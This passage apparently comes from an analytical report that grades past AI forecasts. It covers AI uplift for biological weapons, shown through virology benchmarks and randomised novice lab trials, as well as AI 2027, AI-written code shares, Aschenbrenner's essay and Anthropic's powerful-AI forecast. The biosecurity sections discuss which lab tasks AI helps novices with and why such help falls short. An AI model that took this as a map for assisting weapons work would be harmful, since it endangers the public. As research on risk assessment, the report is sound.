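Some press coverage was careful. The Washington Times (2023) kept both the "substantial risk" and the timeframe of two to three years, and Reuters reported that Amodei thought AI could not yet help to build a biological weapon. Other coverage was looser. In *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns*, Kasperowicz (2023) wrote for Fox News that AI could be "just a few years away" from giving bad actors the capacity for biological attacks. Bloomberg News' *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) opened with the claim that AI was much closer than expected to overtaking human intelligence and even to helping produce weapons of mass destruction. The full headline of TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) added that this "could cause human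 extinction", which Amodei had discussed separately as a long-term risk from autonomous AI.

In July 2025, the period covered by the written warning still had a year left, and the warning was not a prediction that an attack would happen. Someone who remembered only that AI would give terrorists biological weapons in two years would have counted it as a false alarm.

### Tests of knowledge

An AI model outscored experts on a virology test before the two-year mark. The Virology Capabilities Test, which researchers released in April 2025, measures the ability to troubleshoot virology experiments. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities, as METR (2026) recounted. It got 43.8% of the questions right, while the experts averaged 22.1%. The test was meant to cover practical knowledge that is hard to find online, which is close to what Amodei said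 was missing.

Beginners can use some of this knowledge. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices sets of biology questions relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. However, they did worse than the models alone, so they sometimes failed to get a correct answer from the model or didn't trust the correct answer it gave.

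### Written plans

Two studies from January 2024 found little or no benefit from AI in planning. Christopher Mouton and colleagues at RAND had teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with an AI model as well, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on tasks related to creating a biological threat. With a research version of GPT-4, the biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither rise was statistically significant.

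Sceptics could fairly cite these results against anyone who claimed that AI was already dangerous in this way. But the studies used models from 2023, which Amodei had called unreliable, so they are weak evidence about his forecast for 2025 and 2026. Models also sometimes refused to answer participants in the RAND study, so it could not fully measure what those models were able to do.

The results changed with newer models. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a small trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. The plans written with the model scored much higher, but a higher-scoring plan can still fail. In an earlier exercise that Anthropic described in March 2025, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

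### The precautionary safeguards of 2025

Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic's policy requires these protections for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use biological or similar weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this ability in every earlier model. It said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model had the ability.

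OpenAI followed a similar course. In February 2025 it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to reach that point soon. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as "High" in biology, a change that forecasters in one survey had tried to predict. OpenAI also said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice create such a threat.

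These were precautionary safeguards, like OpenAI's later decision about GPT-5.3-Codex and hacking, so neither counts as a correct prediction for Amodei. Their arrival 22 and 24 months after his testimony doesn't confirm his timing either, because a company's failure to rule something out depends on the quality of its tests as well as the capability of its model. The developers were relying on exams that models had already mastered and on few laboratory trials, so they had little evidence that could have reassured them.

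### Novices in the laboratory

The best evidence about novices comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and all had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked without guidance in 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025, so the two-year mark of Amodei's warning fell in the middle of the trial.

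The study randomly assigned 77 participants to have the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, which comes close to meeting Amodei's condition. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The five tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but participants did them as separate exercises with harmless materials.

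The main outcome, which the team had registered in advance, was success at all three "core" tasks. Four people with AI succeeded at all three, as did five people without it.

| Task | Success with AI | Success with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| Virus production (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% |
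| Pipetting (preliminary) | 81.8% | 77.6% |
| RNA measurement (follow-up) | 10.4% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The closest was cell culture, where a gap this large in AI's favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who met the trial's attendance standard, the cell culture gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and one that large would arise by chance only 2.5% of the time. However, the team tested four tasks without correcting for the number of tests. If AI made no difference and the tasks were independent, at least one of the four would show a gap this unlikely about 10% of the time.

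There were other signs of a modest benefit. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the chance of success at a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI could thus have been slightly harmful or quite useful, but a fivefold gain in mid-2025 is very unlikely.

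The trial was too small for success rates this low. Its designers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the internet group's actual rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it cannot show that AI was useless to novices.

Low statistical power matters much less for Amodei's claim that AI might fill in *all* the missing pieces. If AI had done so by the summer of 2025, most of the 77 participants with AI access should have finished, but 73 did not. A determined attacker could spend longer than eight weeks, but would also have to equip a laboratory, obtain materials and join the tasks into one project, none of which the participants had to do.

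### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

The obvious explanation for the gap between exam and laboratory results is tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. The trial provides some support for this. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

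A later analysis by researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND complicates this explanation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for molecular cloning, a task in which participants had to make some choices on a computer before doing any work by hand. In the original data, 56 people had made the right choices but only 12 of them went on to succeed, which suggested a lack of manual skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had followed a workable approach in their last attempt, so the success rate in the hands-on part could be as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

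The models had often given wrong advice on these choices. People who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench, so the others might not have reached 41% even with better advice. Still, the finding matters for later forecasts because developers can correct a model's mistakes faster than beginners can gain years of practice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the most consequential errors and handle poorly written questions better. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also writing for SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

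These are good reasons to expect a better result from a new trial, but they don't replace one. No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026, so the trial evidence stops near the beginning of Amodei's period. The reanalysis makes it unsafe to assume that the 2025 result still held in July 2026.

### What the forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed 77 people about the Active Site trial before they knew the outcome. They included superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these median forecasts for success at all three core tasks:

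| Group | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| 17 virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 27% | 12% |
| **Actual result** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, although the groups were small and Parry and colleagues call the differences between them somewhat noisy. The virologists mainly misjudged beginners rather than AI, and seem to have forgotten how hard their work is for someone who has never done it. They expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, from 30% to 40%, which is very close to the trial team's pooled estimate for the core tasks, a factor of 1.32 with a wide margin of error. The superforecasters expected the rate to double.

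The institute had found forecasters making the opposite error a few months earlier. Its study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, announced in July 2025, surveyed 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Most did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

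So forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on the exam and overestimated how well people using AI would do in the laboratory. Both errors are possible because the tasks differ. A model needs only to know the answer to get an exam question right. For a novice to succeed in the laboratory, the model must know the answer, the novice must ask for it and recognise it, and the novice must then carry it out. If the chances of these three steps are 50%, 50% and 40%, the novice succeeds 10% of the time, and a model that always knew the answer would raise this only to 20%.

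The exam scores also made the models look more reliable to would-be users than they were. A model that gets 43.8% of questions right can beat nearly every virologist and still be wrong more than half the time, and a beginner often can't spot the bad answers that an expert might notice. The molecular cloning results suggest that this mattered a lot. The trial's designers had assumed that 85.5% of the AI group would succeed at the task, but 15.6% did.

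The forecasters' estimates of harm show the same uncertainty about what an exam score means. In the July 2025 study, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the test. AI then matched them, but when Parry and colleagues later asked their own panel about a similar outbreak in 2028, the median was again 0.3%. The fivefold increase that experts had attached to the exam result did not appear in the later forecast, though the two forecasts don't necessarily contradict each other because the panels and definitions differed.

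After learning the trial's result, the forecasters lowered their predictions for a repeat with newer models to a 7% success rate with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of them predicted between 6% and 7.5% for 2026. That agreement could be misleading, because chance alone would move the result of a trial this size by several points. If Rodriguez and colleagues are right about how much the advice has improved, 7% may be too low.

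### Experts and actual attacks

AI may help experts more than novices because experts can ask better questions and catch mistakes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, reports that biologists with doctoral-level training scored nearly twice as well on a written virology task with the model as with the internet alone. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a trial in which experts wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Experts with AI earned 64% of the available marks and those without it earned 37%, a statistically significant difference, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

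These trials support a narrower claim than Amodei's. Helping a trained biologist could be very dangerous, but it does not greatly widen the range of people who can attempt an attack. The trials also measured writing rather than laboratory work. No published trial appears to compare experts with and without AI in the laboratory, so there is least practical evidence about the group that might benefit most.

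No large-scale biological attack using AI is publicly known. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five worrying cases of biological research with Claude, and it blocked the chats (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The users were scientists rather than novices. The cases show that some people with training seek this kind of help, but because the chats were blocked, it is unclear whether the help would have been enough for an attack. The absence of an attack is also weak evidence against the warnings, because few people ever attempt one and precautions prompted by the warnings may have prevented one (the preparedness paradox).

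### Verdicts

Amodei's warning partly came true. AI acquired much of the expert knowledge on time, and the plans people wrote with it improved, but in mid-2025 it did not enable most novices to do the work. This is the only warning here that can count towards the false alarm ratio, because OpenAI's "near future" has no deadline and the panels made forecasts rather than warnings. The ratio for biology is therefore zero or one, depending on how a scorer treats a partial success, and neither figure means much with only one case.

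The table scores Amodei's sentence as he wrote it and then, separately, the flat claim that AI would fill in the missing pieces.

| Claim | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amodei, July 2023, as written** | | | |
| "Substantial risk" that AI fills in all the missing pieces, without safeguards | July 2025 to July 2026 | No probability to score | Cannot be scored |
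| **Amodei, July 2023, as a flat claim** | | | |
| AI has the expert knowledge | July 2025 to July 2026 | o3 beat 94% of virologists on a test by April 2025 | On time |
| AI enables workable written plans | July 2025 to July 2026 | Better plans, but none fully workable in the expert trials | Partly |
| AI enables novices to do the laboratory work | July 2025 | 5.2% succeeded with AI, 6.6% without | Not at all |
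| The same, with 2026 models | July 2026 | No published trial | Cannot be scored |
| AI enables experts to do laboratory work they otherwise could not | July 2026 | No published trial | Cannot be scored |
| People use AI in a large-scale attack | None; Amodei did not forecast one | None publicly known | Cannot be scored |
| **OpenAI, February 2025** | | | |
| Models will meaningfully help novices create known biological threats | "Near future" | "High" safeguards as a precaution; no proof of the capability | Cannot be scored |
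| **Forecasting Research Institute panels** | | | |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the test | After 2030, by most forecasts | Happened by April 2025 | Came true early |
| 7% of novices succeed with AI in a repeat of the trial | End of 2026 | No published repeat | Not yet due |

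## How have warnings about autonomous AI and automated AI research turned out?

Warnings about autonomous AI mostly concern systems that could take over the work of the people who build them. Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, describes the end point, known among researchers as recursive self-improvement, as a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. The company wrote that AI had not reached this point but could do so sooner than most institutions are prepared for. No single test can show how close AI is, so forecasters use milestones such as the share of code that AI writes. Several of those who graded these forecasts had a stake in the result, which matters when judging the grades.

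### AI 2027 and its pace multiplier

The most detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a research group founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through 2027 as AI automates all coding and then leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the numerical predictions ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

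The 65% is an average of "pace of progress" multipliers. A multiplier of 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. In its simplest form, the multiplier is the time the scenario allowed for a change divided by the time the change took. For example, the leading company in the scenario reached a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, about six months after publication, which gives a multiplier of about a third.

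A prediction that fell short can be scored by comparing the actual gain with the predicted gain. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points, or about a fifth of the predicted 13. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, more than the predicted $18 billion.

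In the scenario, the takeoff starts about 21 months after publication and ends about 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would start at 32 months and end at 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their adjusted estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### How the choice of average changes the grade

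The 15 numerical predictions fell into several categories. Averaging by category put progress at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, depending on the type of average, while averaging the predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The direct averages were higher because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on pace.

As a simplified example, suppose the seven computing predictions scored 1.0 each and the other eight, spread evenly over four categories, scored 0.5 each. The average over predictions would be 11 ÷ 15, or 73%, but the average over the five categories would be 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. The authors preferred to average by category because they were less uncertain about the growth of computing power than about what a given amount of it could achieve. That reason is sensible, and the method also gave them a lower score.

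An error in a graph had a larger effect on the score for one measure, the length of coding task that AI completes with 80% success. The authors drew their published forecast line incorrectly. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace of that line, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from their forecasting model. A strict scorer would use the published line, because that was the forecast readers saw, but the model is the better guide to how well the authors understood the trend.

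The 17% grade for AI's effect on the speed of AI research was low for a different reason. One of the graders explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that it mostly reflected a revised estimate of how much AI was speeding up research, rather than of how fast that speedup was growing. After *AI 2027* came out, METR published a randomised trial in which open-source developers took longer over tasks when they could use AI tools. The forecasters then lowered their estimate for early 2025, so their estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their original estimate for the start. In a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, one of them called the grade arguably too harsh. The overestimate still counts as an error, because a forecaster who overestimates the present will expect later milestones too soon even if the growth rate is right.

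The qualitative grades leave more room for judgement. The authors credited themselves with predicting that AI agents would impress people but struggle to become widely used. They admitted that a passage on how companies train models was already true when they published it. They had put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but judged the real lead among American companies to be two months at most.

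Their grade on biological weapons looks generous. They had predicted that AI could substantially help terrorists design such weapons, and judged this on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had moved to stricter safety levels. But both companies did so as a precaution.

An outsider's review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found progress about one month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025. The predictions it checked were for August, only four months after publication, so the result is less of an improvement on the 65% figure than it sounds. A reader replied that a month's delay already meant progress was 20% to 25% slower than projected.

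The AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026 and put progress at 70% to 90% of its predicted pace. Some of the improvement may come from a change in method, because the new grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the large miss on SWE-bench. The project also recorded a new miss on the scenario's prediction, under the heading "China Wakes Up", that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026. It saw no sign that this had happened.

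### Whose forecast was 2027?

The scenario's year was earlier than some of its authors' medians, the dates by which they thought the event had a 50% chance of having happened. Co-author Eli Lifland said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031.

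The table gives both men's medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The April figures are calculated by applying the shift of about a year and a half reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

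| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Several newspapers reported in the winter of 2025–26 that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. They compared the year the authors had thought most likely in April 2025 with a median from the new forecasts, which is a different statistic. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, the most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total passes 50%. Kokotajlo's median had moved two to three years later, so the newspapers were right that his forecast had slipped, but they were wrong to imply that he had been confident about 2027.

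In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An AI reaches this milestone when a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They cited impressive new models and faster growth in METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Some of that growth came from METR's switch to version 1.1 of its tests, which Costa found shortened the apparent doubling time even when the AI systems stayed the same.

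Their August forecasts were slightly earlier still, but with the new condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their previous forecasts had been unclear about this. If governments slow AI down, nobody will be able to score the August forecasts as hits or false alarms.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

Kokotajlo's earlier record is one reason people took *AI 2027* seriously. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) checked 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly counts add up to 19 correct, nine ambiguous or partly correct, and seven wrong.

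Kokotajlo's predictions became less accurate the further ahead he looked, from seven correct out of nine for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024. One clear mistake was his prediction that excitement about AI would begin to fade in 2024. The evaluator also thought that he had, if anything, underestimated the technology, whereas he overestimated it in his 2025 scenario.

The evaluation took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. Its author changed several scores after consulting Lifland. Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the old post could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the years it covered. The grading supports that description, although neither man was disinterested.

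### Did AI write 90% of the code?

Amodei made a much simpler forecast in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. While discussing jobs, he said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months", or between June and September 2025. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it, but only the 90% forecast is firm enough to score.

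But the first sentence doesn't specify whose code he meant, or what counts as code. Seven months later, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to settle whether the forecast had come true in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025). He gave Amodei the benefit of the doubt by considering only Anthropic, although he thought the forecast could also reasonably apply to all professional software engineering, where it was much less accurate.

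Greenblatt then had to choose which code to count. A programmer's work usually enters a company's shared codebase when someone merges it, and most people who talk about how much code an engineer writes have merged code in mind. Programmers also write scripts that they run once and discard. Greenblatt excluded those, along with code that AI models generate during their own training. His estimates for October 2025 show how much the choice matters:

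| What counts | Share written by AI |
|---|---|
| Merged code, in a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% |
| Merged code, across Anthropic | About 50% |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% |

Greenblatt concluded that the forecast was wrong in its ordinary sense. Amodei disagreed. That autumn he told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but then added that it held on many teams but not uniformly. News articles repeated the first answer.

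The estimates are based partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, so outsiders could not check them, and Greenblatt had predicted that Amodei would be wrong. But Amodei's qualification supports the finding. He had also given a range of 70% to 90% in September, and a company-wide figure of 70% would have been a miss. Greenblatt suggested treating the original forecast as roughly a 65% chance of success within six months. That gives a Brier score of 0.42, which is poor, though it covers only one forecast.

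The reported share of Anthropic's code written by AI kept rising. In January 2026 a company spokesperson put it at 70% to 90% company-wide, according to Nolan (2026) in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, said the figure was "pretty much 100%". By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026).

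If AI wrote only a few percent of merged code a month before Amodei spoke, his forecast was bolder than it sounded, because it meant that people at Anthropic would almost stop writing code within half a year. The share passed 80% about 14 months after he spoke, a remarkable change but still short of the 90% he predicted. Greenblatt had guessed that reaching 90% would take nine to 15 months, but the published company-wide figures don't clearly show that it happened even by then.

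AI wrote a smaller share of the code at other companies. Nolan cited a study in *Science* in which AI had written about 29% of the Python functions examined from American programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive had put the share at his company at about 30%.

The share of code written by AI is also a weak measure of automated research. AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code, so the share can rise much faster than useful output. Greenblatt guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of the code, engineers' productivity would less than double. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025, but this too measures the amount of code and doesn't show that research was going eight times as fast.

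### Situational Awareness

In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He predicted an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement, between 2027 and 2029.

The argument rests on "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in the efficiency of training methods. Aschenbrenner expected each to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2, so that together they would multiply effective compute by about ten every year. Nathan Delisle audited this arithmetic in June 2025 and found the pace roughly right, with individual models up to a factor of about three above or below the trend. Even if effective compute grows as forecast,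 models may not be able to do research by 2027, because that also depends on how much capability the growth produces.

Later evaluations covered the essay's broader claims. In March 2026, Jamie Harris found AI revenue well behind the path Aschenbrenner had sketched. A scorecard two years after the essay rated three claims as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The three on track were the growth of effective compute, the surge in investment, and the forecast that models would outpace college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026. Evidence for the last included a score of about 83% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks.

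The claim marked wrong was that open models would fade while secret algorithms gave American companies a lasting lead. Chinese open models were only a few months behind. Aschenbrenner wanted the companies to guard their secrets so that rivals could not catch up. The best models were still proprietary, but a lead of a few months offers much less protection than the essay implied.

The central claim about AI researchers has another year to run. Like Amodei's "substantial risk", "strikingly plausible" gives no probability to score.

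### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic made the most ambitious of these forecasts in a submission to the White House in March 2025. It expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Amodei had written in an earlier essay that such a system could do anything a person can do remotely on a computer, would work alone for days or weeks, and could run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

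Amodei was less definite at the Council on Foreign Relations that same month, saying with 70% to 80% confidence that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in two, three or "maybe four years". That would extend the deadline to 2029, so readers may expect different dates depending on which statement they remember.

In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt set a test for the submission's forecast. He would call it clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not do any of three things: automate AI research and development almost entirely, automate the remote part of scientific research almost entirely at most companies and laboratories, or automate most office jobs that people can do remotely. Anthropic had given no probability, so he assumed about 50% for its forecast. His own probability was 6%. At 50%, Anthropic's Brier score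 will be 0.25 whether or not powerful AI arrives in time. Greenblatt's will be 0.004 if it doesn't and 0.88 if it does.

Greenblatt also worked backwards to estimate what should happen in 2026 if Anthropic was right. AI would make research engineers almost three times as fast by June and about five times as fast by September, and would fully automate research engineering by December.

The evidence on June varies by source. Anthropic staff surveyed in April reported an average speed-up of four times. Kokotajlo thought the staff were probably biased upwards and estimated a speed-up of about two times for coding. Greenblatt estimated 1.7 times for AI research labour as a whole. There is less evidence for the autumn, but ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice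 as quickly as a year earlier. None of this suggests that AI has replaced the engineers.

The best evidence for Anthropic's forecast comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed the same month. On 2 December Anthropic published a counterexample, found by one of its models, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*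 (2026). Latent Space reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI's leaders made broader claims for the model. Greg Brockman said that AGI had arrived, and Jakub Pachocki called the model the automated research intern he had wanted.

The evidence against it comes from ordinary professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. However, two Claude models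 matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, which is well below what would be expected of a system that can do any remote job better than the most capable people.

These findings are compatible because a computer can check a proof. A model can try many approaches to a theorem and discard the failures, but no program can check whether the model has chosen the right question or identified the most important result in a set of data. Anthropic's definition requires excellence in most disciplines and the independence of a good employee. The results in mathematics meet the first requirement in one field, and Epoch AI's tests suggest that public models don't yet meet the second. However, the tasks in those tests came from a single organisation, and the leading companies have stronger models that they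 have not released.

The forecast is not yet due, but it looks more likely to be wrong than right. Amodei's later statements also allow more time. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. In June he thought it likely if existing trends continued for "only a year or two longer", meaning until sometime between mid-2027 and mid-2028. He did not present either statement as a revision, and a scorer should use the date in Anthropic's submission.

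### Verdicts

Four entries in the table count towards the false alarm ratio: the two sets of *AI 2027* predictions for 2025, Amodei's forecast about code (counted once) and Aschenbrenner's about graduates. The ratio is one in four if a partial success counts as a hit and one in two if it counts as a false alarm. All four entries describe milestones on the way to automated research rather than dangers in themselves. Counting each set of *AI 2027* predictions as one warning is also crude. The ratio leaves out the 2021 scenario, which mixed AI capabilities with business and politics.

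The usual error here was expecting progress too soon, whereas the NCSC's mistakes about cyber attacks came from expecting too little. The choice of forecasters may explain some of the difference, since people who write scenarios about rapid progress tend to expect it. The graders also belonged to a small circle. Greenblatt thanked Kokotajlo for comments on both of his posts, and Lifland influenced the grading of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario and helped grade his own.

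| Claim | Deadline | Graded by | Outcome by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kokotajlo, August 2021** | | | | |
| 35 predictions about AI and its effects | 2022 to 2024 | An outsider, after consulting Lifland | 19 correct, 9 partly, 7 wrong | Partly |
| ***AI 2027*, April 2025** | | | | |
| Numerical predictions for 2025 | End of 2025 | Its authors | About 65% of the predicted pace | Partly |
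| Qualitative predictions for 2025 | End of 2025 | Its authors | Most on pace | On time |
| Full automation of coding, then superintelligence | End of 2027 | – | – | Not yet due |
| **Amodei, March 2025** | | | | |
| AI writes 90% of code at Anthropic | September 2025 | Greenblatt | About 50% in October 2025; over 80% by May 2026 | Not at all |
| AI writes 90% of code everywhere | September 2025 | Greenblatt, in passing | About 30% in the available figures | Not at all |
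| AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | – | True of some engineers | Cannot be scored |
| **Aschenbrenner, June 2024** | | | | |
| AI outpaces college graduates at knowledge work | 2025 or 2026 | An outsider | High scores on tests of professional tasks | On time |
| AI can do an AI researcher's work | End of 2027 | Outsiders, so far | Strong at coding; weaker at independent research | Not yet due |
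| **Anthropic, March 2025** | | | | |
| Powerful AI emerges | Early 2027; July 2027 in Greenblatt's test | – | Major proofs, but below Epoch AI's staff standard | Not yet due |

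## Do panels of forecasters expect AI capabilities too early or too late?

Panels of forecasters have mostly expected AI to do well on tests later than it did, but their errors about its wider effects have gone in both directions. Asking a group of people the same questions in advance and scoring all their answers is a fairer test than looking back at the best-known warnings. Those warnings are probably bolder than most forecasts, because a prediction that AI will improve about as fast as it did last year seldom makes the news.

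### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

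| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (expert knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
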